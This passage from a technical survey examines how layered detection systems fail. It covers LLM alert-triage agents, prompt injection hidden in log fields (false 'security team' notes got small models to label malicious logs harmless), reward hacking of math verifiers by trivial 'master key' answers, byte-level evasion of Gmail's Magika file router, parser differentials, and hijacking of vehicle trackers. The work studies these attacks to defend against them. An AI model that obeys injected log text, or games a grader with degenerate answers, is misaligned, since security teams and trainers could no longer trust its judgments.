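One example comes from the sound software of Android phones. The code rejects any number above 16 before using it to limit a loop that writes to a list of 16 entries, so a warning that the loop can write past the end of the list looks false. But the number is a 64-bit integer, and the next line converts it to 32 bits. The value $-(2^{32}-17)$ passes the check because it is below 16. The conversion turns it into 17, and the loop writes past the end of the list. An earlier filter based on a language model had dismissed this warning, and so had human reviewers.

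Their system, EVIDENT, leaves the decision to an analyser called Frama-C/Eva, which tracks every value each variable could take. This analyser is too slow to run precisely on a whole operating-system kernel, so the language model writes a small program, called a harness, that sets up only the part of the kernel relevant to the warning. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if the analyser shows that the error can't occur in the harness. If the analysis fails or runs out of time, the warning stays, which is the opposite of SLIFER's fail-open policy.

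The language model could still write a harness that hides a bug, for instance by limiting the number in the example to between 0 and 16. EVIDENT checks that the harness allows every value of each relevant numeric input, that the analysis reaches the suspected line, and that the harness skips no steps on the way.

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android drivers, including 40 confirmed bugs. With four language models, it removed 48.8% to 63.8% of the false warnings and none of the bugs. Filters that let GPT-5.5 make the final decision removed more false warnings but also dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs. Their accuracy was still 73% to 76.5%, compared with 71% for EVIDENT. It was higher because false warnings made up four-fifths of the test.

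Zero misses out of 40 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. The test also somewhat favours EVIDENT, because Li and colleagues had debugged their checks on the same 200 warnings, though with a different language model. The checks catch common mistakes in a harness but don't prove that it preserves every run that matters. Even so, the design makes the exception much harder to forge, because EVIDENT doesn't dismiss a warning just for looking false.

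### Language models that close security alerts

Companies monitor their networks with rules that raise alerts about suspicious events, and analysts decide which alerts to investigate. *CORTEX* (2025) describes security teams that receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and cites studies in which up to about 99% of alerts were false.

The best argument for an automatic filter is that even a bad one can help analysts find more real alerts when they can't review them all. Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive in a day, 100 of them real, and analysts have time for 500. If they pick at random, they find about 5 real ones. A filter that wrongly closes 40% of the real alerts but correctly closes 95% of the false ones leaves 60 real and 495 false. If the analysts pick 500 of those 555 at random, they find about 54 real ones.

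A filter could realistically lose 40% of the alerts that come from an attack. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity on a company network, including an attack. They gave language-model agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. An agent could search the surrounding logs before either closing an alert or passing it to an analyst. They compared five common ways of organising the agent's work. The best wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst 70.2%.

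Many of the errors came from searches that found nothing. Four of the five methods closed at least 88% of the attack alerts in these cases, although an empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Asking an agent to review its own decision introduced more errors than it fixed. One method of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

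Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which uses three agents. One proposes a decision, another looks for contradictions and missing evidence, and the third decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA closed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. It passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and 18.0% of all alerts were real, so it also removed nearly all the false ones.

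However, the test was easier than it appears from these figures. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no false ones. A fixed instruction never to close alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts, fewer than AIDA did. Nobody could have known to choose that instruction before seeing the answers, but the experiment still mostly measures how agents handle one kind of alert from one attack. It provides little evidence about stealthier activity. For example, the sample contained only two alerts about an attacker gaining higher privileges.

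The attack in these recordings also predates the agents, so it includes nothing meant to mislead them. A real attacker could try to mislead them, because logs record the web addresses a visitor requests and the user names they try, and the visitor can put any text in either. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, added instructions to such fields in artificial logs of attacks and asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to classify each log.

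Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked. False claims of authority, written as notes from the security team, got 68% of malicious logs labelled harmless. Marking each field as untrusted data cut this to 15%. Filtering out suspicious phrases (22%) and restricting the model to a fixed set of answers (33%) did no better, although they look like stronger defences. When the model had to write a summary, forged formatting that mimicked the end of the log led it to omit or play down the attack in 96% of cases without a defence and 38% with the fixed format.

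These figures come from one model that is now old, and newer models may be much harder to mislead in this way. Pandey and Bhujang's own results show how quickly such figures become outdated. Their simulation, calibrated on earlier research, predicted that plain orders would work 92% of the time.

In the example with 10,000 alerts, the filter is worse than no filter against an attacker who can reliably get alerts closed. Analysts who picked alerts at random would see one in twenty of that attacker's alerts, but with the filter they see none. An operator can keep some of the protection of random selection by sending a random sample of closed alerts to a person. Pandey and Bhujang recommend letting a model advise against action only when a program can check the evidence, which is close to what EVIDENT does for code.

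### Phishing detectors that need a brand and a wrong address

A phishing page imitates a trusted site to steal passwords. One kind of detector flags a page only if an image model recognises a known brand on it and a rule finds that the page's web address doesn't belong to that brand. The rule exempts the brand's own sites. Without it, the detector would flag a bank's real login page, because that page shows the bank's logo too.

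This exception is of the strong kind because an attacker can choose an address that looks like the bank's, but can't use the bank's actual domain without taking over part of its systems. It is weaker when a brand runs a public service, such as one for hosting forms or documents. Strangers' pages may then be under the brand's own domain, and the rule will clear a fake login page there. Designers can reduce this risk by listing the exact addresses where a brand asks for passwords.

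The attacker can also target the model instead of the address. If a small change to the logo stops the model from recognising the brand, the rule has no list of addresses to compare with, and the page passes however suspicious its address is. The same happens if the detector has no entry for the brand. The rule prevents false alarms very well but can't catch any page the model misses. An independent address check joined by OR, such as a rule that flags recently registered domains with a password form, could catch such pages but would add false alarms.

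### Graders that accept what a rule rejected

Overrides also appear in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model answers problems, and a grader called a verifier compares each answer with the correct one to decide whether to reward it. If the verifier rewards some kind of wrong answer and the model happens to produce it, training makes that kind of answer more likely, even if nobody intends an attack.

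The usual verifier is a set of hand-written rules for deciding whether two expressions are equal. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that when such rules accept an answer, it is correct more than 99% of the time, but that the rules accept only 86% of correct answers on average. For example, they can reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". On a collection of general science questions, one rule-based verifier accepted 47% of correct answers.

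Huang and colleagues therefore tested a hybrid in which a language model rechecks the answers that the rules reject and can accept them. When a small, general-purpose model did the rechecking, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using rules alone. On the science questions, the gain was 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check.

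They then fine-tuned the small verifier. On a fixed test set, it now recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and made fewer mistakes when accepting answers. But when it was used to train a model, the reward shot up after about 450 iterations while the true quality of the answers, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The model had begun to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, or with long stretches of meaningless text, and the verifier accepted these answers. The rules alone would never have accepted them, but the verifier could override the rules' rejections.

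Huang and colleagues tested various verifiers on 13 kinds of wrong answer to see how common the weakness is. The table shows how often each verifier accepted four of these kinds and, where available, the share of wrongly rejected answers it recovered in the earlier test.

| Verifier | Correct answers recovered | Misleading opening | Explanation as answer | Empty symbols | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
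| Small general model | 49% | 21.7% | 25.5% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 62% | 35.0% | 27.6% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| General-verifier | 86% | 22.1% | 28.5% | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 78% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | not given | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

General-verifier recovered the most correct answers but was still easy to fool, so a test on ordinary answers is a poor measure of robustness. The general model before fine-tuning was also easy to fool, yet it caused no trouble in training. Huang and colleagues think the model they were training was too weak to find the flaw. The table doesn't fully explain the failure of the fine-tuned version either. Fine-tuning made it less likely to accept gibberish in this test, yet gibberish was one of the two things that fooled it during training.

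*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) calls trivial answers that win a reward "master keys". According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, master keys fooled some judges as much as 80% to 90% of the time, and the affected models included GPT-4o and Claude 4. The survey says larger models were more vulnerable because they tend to solve the problem themselves instead of examining the given answer. Huang and colleagues, however, found that larger models were generally harder to fool, with exceptions, especially among models specialised in mathematics. The two results come from different trick answers and models, so size alone is a poor basis for trusting a verifier.

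xVerify instead outputs its verdict directly, without first writing out its reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that this leaves a misleading answer less text to influence, and that training on a choice between right and wrong teaches the verifier to ignore irrelevant features. When they used xVerify-3B in the hybrid, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and the model being trained kept improving. That model again had 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might find flaws that it did not.

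## File-type routers, parsers and other steps before the detector

An override cancels an alarm that a detector has already raised, but a router can cause a miss earlier by sending a harmful file to a detector not built to recognise it.

Mail providers use routers because specialised scanners for programs, scripts or PDFs take too many resources to run on every sample (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, *Magika*, 2024). By 2024, their model, Magika, was identifying the types of hundreds of billions of files a week in Gmail and Google Drive. It takes about 5.8 milliseconds per file, so 100 billion files a week would need about 950 processors. A scanner that took three seconds per file, like the emulation in SLIFER, would need about 500,000.

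### How misrouting lowers detection

Let $k(x)$ be the scanner that the router picks for file $x$, and let $E_k$ be the set of harmful files that scanner $k$ passes. A harmful file gets through when it belongs to $E_{k(x)}$. If every scanner examined every file, they would form an OR combination, and the attacker would need a file that belongs to all the sets at once. With a router, the file only has to belong to the set of the scanner that receives it:

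$$\bigcap_k E_k\ \subseteq\ E_{\text{routed}}\ \subseteq\ \bigcup_k E_k.$$

A routed system is therefore at least as hard to evade as an AND combination of the same scanners, and at most as hard as an OR combination. In practice it can be almost as easy to evade as the AND combination, because a scanner for Windows programs passes almost any PDF. An attacker who can get a PDF sent to that scanner needs to do little else to evade detection, however good the PDF scanner is.

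Suppose the right scanner catches 95% of malicious files and the wrong one catches 5%. If the router sends a share $m$ of them to the wrong scanner, the detection rate is

$$0.95\,(1-m)+0.05\,m=0.95-0.9\,m.$$

A router that misroutes 1% of ordinary malware lowers the detection rate by less than one percentage point. If an attack raises the misrouted share $m$ to 90%, detection falls from 95% to 14%. The table shows how much each improvement would help against that attack.

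| Change to the system | Detection under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| The right scanner catches 99% | 14.4% |
| The wrong scanner catches 25% | 32% |
| The attack misroutes only 45% of files | 54.5% |

Improving the best scanner is nearly useless here, since only a tenth of the malicious files reach it.

### The attack on Gmail's router

Google had good reasons to add a learned router, Magika. Most older tools identify file types by hand-written patterns, which trivial differences can defeat. One of the most widely used tools, `file`, labelled a piece of JavaScript as plain text until the spaces around an equals sign were removed. In a test on 1.2 million files of 113 types, Magika had an average F1 of 99%, while the best existing tool reached 88%. According to Google figures quoted by Nasr and colleagues, adding Magika let specialised document scanners examine 11% more files.

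Magika's developers said when they released it that they had not designed it to withstand attacks. Gmail used it alongside rule-based file-type checks, after the signature scan and before the specialised scanners. Nasr and colleagues assumed that an attacker with a new malicious file could get past the signatures, and focused on the routing.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, whatever its size (the first 512, the last 512 and 512 from the middle), so an attacker can ignore the rest. Because Google had published the model's parameters, Nasr and colleagues could calculate which of those bytes most affected its output. Their attack program tried new values at the most promising positions, kept the best change and repeated the process. They tested it on 1,130 files, ten of each type. When the files didn't have to keep working, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90%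 of them.

To keep the files working, Nasr and colleagues then changed only bytes that the program opening the file ignores, such as those in comments and descriptive metadata. Most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 such bytes near the start of the file. Changing 13 bytes was enough for the attack to succeed 90% of the time across the seven formats tested (PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG images, JavaScript and Linux programs), and it always succeeded when there was no limit on the number of bytes. Word and Excel files needed the most changes.

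The 90% figure is less reliable than the total of 1,130 files makes it seem. There were ten files per type, so only 70 were in the seven formats. The files also came from Magika's test set, and Fratantonio and colleagues had excluded every VirusTotal file that an antivirus engine flagged, so most were presumably harmless. This probably matters little for misrouting, because Magika judges only a file's type. But the only files for which Nasr and colleagues checked that malicious behaviour survived were those in their demonstration against Gmail.

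### Extension rules and the demonstration against Gmail

In that demonstration, fooling Magika was not enough at first, because Gmail also has rules about file extensions. Its interface immediately rejects an attachment called "sample.exe". Gmail appears to send a malicious file whose name ends in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classifies it. In both cases the extension rule determines how the file is handled, so Magika's mistake has no effect.

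But the rules depend on the file's name, which the sender chooses. When Nasr and colleagues removed the extension, neither rule applied, and Gmail had to identify the type from the contents, using Magika and the older pattern-based tools. The researchers had altered the file to fool both. With Gmail's permission, they sent one malicious PDF this way, and it arrived in a second account they controlled.

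The extension rules still had some value, because on many computers the victim must rename a file without an extension before opening it. A designer could make the attack harder still by scanning such files more thoroughly, for instance with the scanners for all the common document types. This would add little work if few legitimate attachments lack an extension, which an operator can check.

Another option is to use several routers and run every scanner they select, so that a file misses the right scanner only if every router misidentifies it. In the worked example, if a second router recognised half of the files that fooled the first, misrouting would drop from 90% to 45% and detection would rise to at least 54.5%. The gain disappears if the attacker can fool both routers with the same file, as Nasr and colleagues did.

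### Five defences that an attacker could imitate

Nasr and colleagues then looked for a way to keep Magika public while making the version inside Gmail harder to attack. The new production model would have secret parameters, but an attacker could still download the public model and the training code, collect similar files, train substitute models and try a transfer attack. The researchers ran this attack against five existing kinds of defence.

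Retraining the same design from a different random starting point gives a model with different parameters. An attack built on one such model and used on another succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes. But an attacker can train many substitute models and look for changes that fool all of them. Such changes exploit what the models have in common, and with enough substitutes the attack became almost as effective as one with direct access to the target model.

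Changing the number and size of the network's layers made attacks harder to transfer when the attacker had only one substitute model. The attacks' success rate rose again when the attacker trained multiple substitutes with varied layers.

**Shifted inputs.** The production model can read slices of the file that start at secret positions, up to a few hundred bytes away from the public ones. This considerably lowered the success rate of attacks that used a single substitute model. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes, each with different random positions, had a success rate above 90%. An attacker who first sent probe files to Gmail's model could use its classifications to narrow down the positions, and needed fewer substitutes.

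**Adversarial training** means training the model on modified inputs, as Floris and colleagues did with firewall rules. The model resisted about as many changed bytes as it had seen in training, but attacks that changed more bytes succeeded nearly every time. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when training covered changes of ten bytes, and to below 90% when it covered fifteen. If those percentages held for Gmail's traffic, the two-point loss would mean two billion more misidentified files for every 100 billion.

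**Dissimilar gradients.** A model's gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input most increases its error. Transfer attacks work partly because different models have similar gradients. This defence changes the public model so that its gradients point away from those of the private one. If $f$ is the private model and $f'$ the public one, the defender fine-tunes $f'$ to minimise

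$$\mathcal L_{\text{error}}(f')+\lambda\,\text{sim}(\nabla f,\nabla f'),$$

where the second term measures how closely the gradients align and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. The public model stayed accurate, and attacks built on it alone transferred less well. An attacker who knew about the defence could apply the same procedure to make further models, and attacks that fooled all of these needed far fewer changed bytes.

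In every defense except adversarial training, the defender's secret was one option from a set that the attacker could sample. A 512-byte slice has a limited number of sensible starting positions, and networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar things wherever they start. Adversarial training also failed against larger changes.

### Preprocessing with a secret key

The defence Google deployed uses a much larger family. It borrows from AES, a standard encryption method that uses a secret key to scramble 16-byte blocks of data over several rounds. Gmail's version of Magika divides its 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks and applies a single round to each before passing them to the neural network. Google trained the network on bytes scrambled with the same key.

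A single round is a compromise, because full encryption would completely change a block whenever one bit changed, and the network could learn very little about file types. More rounds sharply reduced accuracy. With one round, identical blocks still produce identical results, so the network can learn each format's recurring patterns. Nasr and colleagues report that one round had no large effect on accuracy and added less than a microsecond per file.

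Without the key, an attacker can't calculate how changing a byte will change what the network receives. The attacker can train substitutes with other keys, but there are far too many keys to try them all. Nasr and colleagues trained 512 substitutes with different keys and searched for changes that fooled all of them. With 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. Some of those successes may have been ordinary mistakes on heavily altered files.

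This is a large improvement on 90% success with five bytes, but it applies only to transfer attacks. Someone with full access to the deployed system, including the key, could attack it as before, and so could someone who tested attacks directly on the deployed model. Nasr and colleagues report that direct testing works better than transfer. It would be harder for outsiders to do this with Gmail, since they would have to send an attachment for each attempt and might learn only whether it arrived.

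Fifty bytes isn't a natural limit either. Many formats allow far more changes, and even random changes cause errors if there are enough of them. Nasr and colleagues say they did not solve the problem of adversarial examples. They aimed to stop the router from being the easiest component to attack, and they probably succeeded against attackers who rely on the public model.

### Files that fit two formats

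An attacker can also cause misrouting without studying a model, by using a polyglot, which is a file that is valid in two or more formats. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) explains the danger for detectors that identify the format first. If the router reports only one of the formats, a learned detector may extract the wrong features, and a signature engine may compare the file with the wrong signatures.

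A polyglot file is valid as more than one type, so a router that returns only one type gives an incomplete answer, however accurate it is. The system needs either a router that can return several types, with a scan for each, or a separate check that detects polyglots and sends them elsewhere. The 2024 work proposes a trained detector for this check.

The mail scanner example assumes that the signature engine checks every file against every signature. Some real engines save time by choosing signatures according to file type. If the router then assigns a polyglot the wrong type, that single error can make both the signatures and the learned classifier fail, even though the two components seem independent.

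In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, Jana and Shmatikov (2012) tested 36 antivirus scanners with five simple viruses already in standard databases. They altered only the information that describes the file and left the malicious code unchanged. They found 45 ways to evade detection, and every scanner was vulnerable to some of them. Three also worked against the scanner Gmail used at the time, which the researchers knew nothing about.

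Jana and Shmatikov divided these attacks into two kinds. "Chameleon" attacks make the detector misidentify the file's type. "Werewolf" attacks don't disguise the type but make the detector parse the file's structure incorrectly.

### When two programs read the same file differently

A parser is the part of a program that works out a file's structure, for example by finding the scripts inside a document. The detector has one parser, $P_d$, and the program that the victim uses to open the file has another, $P_v$. The detector raises an alarm if

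$$f\big(P_d(x)\big)\ge t,$$

but the harm depends on $P_v(x)$. If $P_d$ misses the malicious script and $P_v$ finds it, the file does its damage even if $f$ makes no mistakes about what it receives.

PDFs are the best-documented case. In *Extract Me If You Can*, Carmony, Zhang and colleagues (2016) modified Adobe Reader to record any JavaScript that ran automatically when a PDF opened. They ran 163,306 PDFs collected in February 2015 through this tool and four others that look for JavaScript. On average, the four missed the JavaScript in 22.5% of the malicious files where Adobe Reader had run some. One missed it in only 11 of 1,443 such files, while the other three each missed it in about 30%.

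Some misses came from bugs in the tools, such as mishandling a comment that the PDF standard requires parsers to ignore. Others happened because no tool implemented the whole format. Adobe Reader itself also departs from the standard, because its makers wanted it to open damaged or badly written files, so even a detector that follows the standard exactly will disagree with it.

Carmony and colleagues then took a malicious PDF that 30 of 55 antivirus scanners detected. They re-encoded its contents in ways that Adobe Reader could decode but many detectors could not, checking each time that the attack still worked. None of 57 scanners detected the final version.

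PDFrate, a learned detector that scores a file's structure and metadata, was affected less because hiding the script changed few of the features it used. Its estimates of the chance that the file was malicious fell from between 86% and 91%, depending on the training data, to between 66% and 82%. When the researchers also moved the malicious code into an ordinary tax form, the estimates dropped to between 2% and 11%. Under OR, a structural model like this could have caught the file with only the script hidden after the signatures failed, if its threshold was low enough, but it would hardly have helped against the tax form.

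### Using the victim's own parser

The most direct remedy is to give the detector the same parser as the program under attack. Carmony and colleagues tried this with PJScan, a learned detector that classifies JavaScript taken from PDFs. PJScan's original parser found JavaScript in 1,021 of 1,453 malicious files (70%), and PJScan detected 68% of the 1,453. It therefore flagged about 97% of the malicious files in which the parser found JavaScript, and the parser caused nearly all its misses.

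With the parser from one version of Adobe Reader, detection rose to 96% and false alarms rose from 0.18% to 0.32%. The comparison slightly favors the Reader parser because the researchers left out files that this version of Reader could not open. They argue that a company could block those files without inconveniencing anyone.

This remedy has several costs:

- It took 3.9 seconds per file on average, compared with 0.05 for the original parser, mainly because the system had to reset a virtual machine each time.
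- Each version of Adobe Reader reads files slightly differently, so each needs its own extractor, which takes a few hours of manual work.
- The tool records only code that runs on opening, and it missed nine malicious files that waited for the user to do something.

A company that controls which software its staff use could accept these drawbacks. A public mail service doesn't know which programs its users will open an attachment with, so it would have to reproduce the behavior of many of them.

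Correcting the detector's parser takes fewer resources and works against particular attacks. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, notes that one way of hiding content fails once the parser reads files as Adobe Reader does. But Jana and Shmatikov doubted that anyone could remove all the differences this way, because many formats have vague specifications and a detector has to copy the bugs and tolerance of every program that might open the file. Even a difference that seems safe, such as a detector's attempt to analyse files with invalid checksums when it scans an archive, can help an attacker.

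### Archives and email in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on other formats supports that pessimism. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 ZIP parsers written in 19 programming languages, using a program that generates odd files and looks for differences. Almost every pair of parsers read some files differently. The researchers sorted these differences into 14 types, ten of them new, and used some to get past email security gateways. Gmail was among the services that paid them for reporting the problems. Word documents, Android apps and Java programs are also ZIP archives, so the same differences can affect them.

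MIME is the standard for packing attachments into an email. Mail programs differ in how they unpack messages that break its rules, so they can disagree about an attachment before any scanner receives it. *Inbox Invasion* (Black Hat Asia, 2025) reports tests of 16 attachment detectors, including those of Gmail and iCloud, and seven mail programs, which revealed 19 new ways to evade detection.

Andarzian, in *Email smuggling with differential fuzzing of MiME parsers*, also found many differences between mail parsers, but few that an attacker could exploit. In one case, a message contained conflicting statements about how its content was encoded. The mail program Evolution followed one, and the spam filter SpamAssassin followed the other. An attacker can exploit such a difference only if the victim's program is the one that recovers the harmful content.

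The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) warned that antivirus products could not unpack ZIP files with a false entry for the compression method. It withdrew the warning in March 2026 because further tests showed that standard unpacking tools could not open the files either. Only a special program could recover the contents, and an attacker who can already run such a program on the victim's machine has less need to get anything past the mail scanner. CERT/CC still suggested that antivirus products raise an alert on such files.

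### Raising an alarm when a file is ambiguous

A mail system can refuse to deliver an ambiguous file instead of guessing how the victim's program will read it. *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery* (Chen, 2026), an Internet-Draft, which is a proposal without the force of a standard, proposes that mail gateways check the structure of messages on arrival and decode them strictly. A gateway could also rebuild each message so that it has only one reasonable reading, then deliver the rebuilt copy. But rebuilding changes the bytes, which can invalidate a digital signature.

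A rule that blocks ambiguous files responds directly to an attacker's attempt to confuse the parser, but how often it raises false alarms depends heavily on the parsers involved. In tests by Carmony and colleagues, the tool libpdfjs found no JavaScript in 435 files where Adobe Reader had run some. Of these, 429 were malicious, so a rule that blocked files on this disagreement would have worked very well. With another tool, jsunpack-n, the same rule would have blocked 151 files, 140 of them harmless.

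## Tracking and memory rules around a vision model in vehicles

The camera in a car supplies 20 or 30 images a second. A learned object detector draws boxes around the vehicles, people and signs it recognises in each image, and hand-written code combines these boxes over time. If the car reacted to each frame separately, it would brake at every false detection and lose track of the vehicle ahead whenever the detector missed it. An attacker who fools the detector has evaded one component, but end-to-end evasion requires the car to do something wrong as a result.

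### How a tracker works

The usual code for this job is a multi-object tracker. It keeps a record called a track for each object, with the object's position, size and velocity. For every new frame, it goes through these steps:

1. It predicts where each tracked object should now appear.
2. It pairs the predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch usually depends on overlap, which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.
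3. It corrects each track using the box paired with it.
4. It creates a track for a new object once the detector has found it in $H$ frames in a row, and deletes a track that has had no matching box for $R$ frames in a row.

A Kalman filter does the predicting and correcting. In one dimension, with time measured in frames, an object at position $p$ with velocity $v$ should next appear at $\hat p=p+v$. If the matching box is actually at $z$, the filter updates both numbers:

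$$p=\hat p+K_p\,(z-\hat p),\qquad v\leftarrow v+K_v\,(z-\hat p).$$

If the designer assumes that the detector is noisy, the gains $K_p$ and $K_v$ are smaller and the filter relies more on its own prediction. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommendation to set $H$ to 0.2 seconds and $R$ to two seconds, which is 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second.

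### Protection against short failures

Suppose a tracker deletes a track after 30 missed frames, and an attack hides an object in each frame with probability 0.9, independently. The chance that the attack hides the object in all 30 frames of a given window is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. If the probability per frame is 0.98, the chance is about 55%. An attack that usually succeeds on single images can therefore rarely succeed against the tracker.

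The attacker usually has more than one chance to cause a long enough run of misses, though. If the object is in view for 60 frames, a run of 30 misses can start at any of the first 31. The chance of at least one such run is 17% if the probability of a miss in each frame is 0.9, and 87% if it is 0.98.

It is also doubtful that the detector fails independently from frame to frame, as it was for separate components. A printed pattern that fools the detector at one distance and angle will probably fool it again a thirtieth of a second later. In the extreme case, an attack hides the object in every frame on nine drives out of ten and in no frame on the tenth. Its success rate per frame is still 90%, but it also defeats the tracker on 90% of drives.

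Jia and colleagues argue that hiding an object from a tracker with $R=60$ takes a success rate above 98%, which no attack had reached in 2019. Their figure is 59 frames out of 60, so it marks roughly where such attacks start to be practical, and an attack above it can still fail. It also depends on the long two-second limit. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) found much shorter limits in the settings of two open-source driving systems, 6 frames in Baidu's Apollo and 5 in Autoware. If an attack has an independent 90% chance of hiding an object in each frame, it hides the object for the whole of a given six-frame window 53% of the time.

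### How a few bad frames can persist

The same code can also make an attack last longer. In an attack that Jia and colleagues call tracker hijacking, a patch on the back of a car makes the detector stop reporting the real box and report a similar one slightly to the side. The false box is close enough to the predicted one for the tracker to accept it, so the filter estimates that the car is moving sideways.

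For example, suppose a car stays at position 100 in the image, its box is 80 pixels wide, $K_p=0.5$ and $K_v=0.4$. In each attacked frame, the false box is 20 pixels to the right of the predicted one. After one frame, the tracker predicts position 118, and the real box still overlaps the predicted box by 63%. If the attack stops there, the track recovers. After two frames, the prediction is 144 and the overlap is 29%. After three, the prediction is 178 and the overlap is about 1%. If a match requires 30% overlap, two attacked frames are enough to detach the track from the car.

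The detector then works correctly again, but the detached track continues to drift for up to $R$ frames, and the real car has no track until the detector has found it in $H$ frames. An attacker can use this to move a parked car's track into the lane, which may cause an emergency stop, or to move the track of a car ahead out of the lane, which may cause a crash.

A larger $R$ makes objects harder to hide but also makes a hijacked track last longer. A larger $H$ filters out more phantom objects but leaves the real car untracked for longer after a hijack. With the recommended settings, a false obstacle can last two seconds, while the real car is missing for only 0.2 seconds, in which a vehicle at 35 mph travels about three metres. The false braking that a single hijack can cause is therefore probably more dangerous than the brief loss of the real car, though a patch that stays in view can cause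 repeated hijacks.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack by altering 20 recorded video clips and used no printed patches. The attack needed two to three altered frames on average, and with three it succeeded nearly 100% of the time. An attack that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time unless it lasted for $R$ frames. Exploiting the tracker's error correction instead of outlasting it reduced the number of attacked frames needed from 60 to about three.

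A later test suggests that the 2019 attack was less reliable than it appeared. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran it against Apollo's tracker and got success rates of 24.8% with three detectors and 8.3% with a fourth. The 2019 attack often erased the box without producing a usable replacement, or left the box almost unchanged. Their own attack first makes sure that the false box exists, then adjusts its position. It succeeded in 98.1% of digital tests on combinations of four detectors and four trackers.

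They then printed a patch 29 inches square, put it on the back of a real car and filmed it. The attack succeeded in 77.5% of 40 videos (85% in bright light and 70% inside a parking structure). The attacker needed full knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker, because most trackers work in much the same way.

### Confusing the tracker by walking

An attacker can exploit the tracker without causing any detection errors. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who make a tracker swap their identity with another person's just by moving in a certain way. In one version, the attacker hurries up behind another pedestrian and stops suddenly. The Kalman filter assumes steady motion, so it predicts that the attacker will keep moving to about where the other person is. The tracker pairs predicted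 boxes with detected ones to minimize the total mismatch, and the swapped pairing can now have the smaller total. A driving system would then predict each person's path from the other's history.

In simulation, with computer-controlled movement, the attack always succeeded against SORT, a simple tracker that the attacker knew in full. The same movements, designed for SORT, succeeded 45% to 93% of the time against five other trackers. People who tried simplified versions in front of a real camera succeeded in at most 45% of attempts. Ordinary crossing paths caused swaps in up to 20% of cases without any attack.

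Some trackers also use a learned model to compare how objects look. When the attacker and target wore different clothes, this comparison made all three trackers that used it harder to confuse overall, though one of them, Deep OC-SORT, still swapped the two in at least 20% of attempts. StrongSORT, the most robust, never swapped them in those trials, but when they dressed alike, it did so in 15% of trials in one of the three scenarios. In simulation, where the two looked identical, the trackers that compared appearance were often easier to confuse than those that used motion alone.

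Trackers with learned memory have the same problem as those with hand-written memory. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) describes attacks on trackers of the learned kind. Simulated blur and noise cut even the more robust trackers' accuracy at linking objects between frames by 8 to 9 points, and the attacks did more damage in crowded scenes.

### From missed signs to traffic violations

A tracker's output matters only because it affects how the car drives. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks that hide stop signs would make a car run them. They printed the altered signs, placed them at the roadside and filmed them along the direction of driving, from 45 metres away down to 4. They then measured how often four detectors missed the signs in each distance range. They ran a complete driving system in a simulator, with a Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's planner and standard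 controllers, and randomly deleted detections at those rates.

The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, averaged over all distances. None caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph. They worked mainly at long range, and the tracker had a stable track of the sign before the car reached the last point where it could stop in time. At 30 mph, that point is about 15 metres from the stop line. One detector still found the altered sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

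Even the 71% figure overstates the attack's effect. It was measured on YOLOv2, which could not detect an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same distances, YOLOv2 missed an unaltered sign in about 66% of frames, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

They then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's motion and braking. During training, they showed the patch at each size in proportion to how often a moving camera would record that size, and only at distances where a missed detection could still affect braking. The table compares the original and redesigned attacks.

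| Attack and detector | Frames missed, all distances | Frames missed, critical distances | Violations after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71% → 88% | 33% → 85% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53% → 70% | 34% → 66% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41% → 62% | 27% → 57% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

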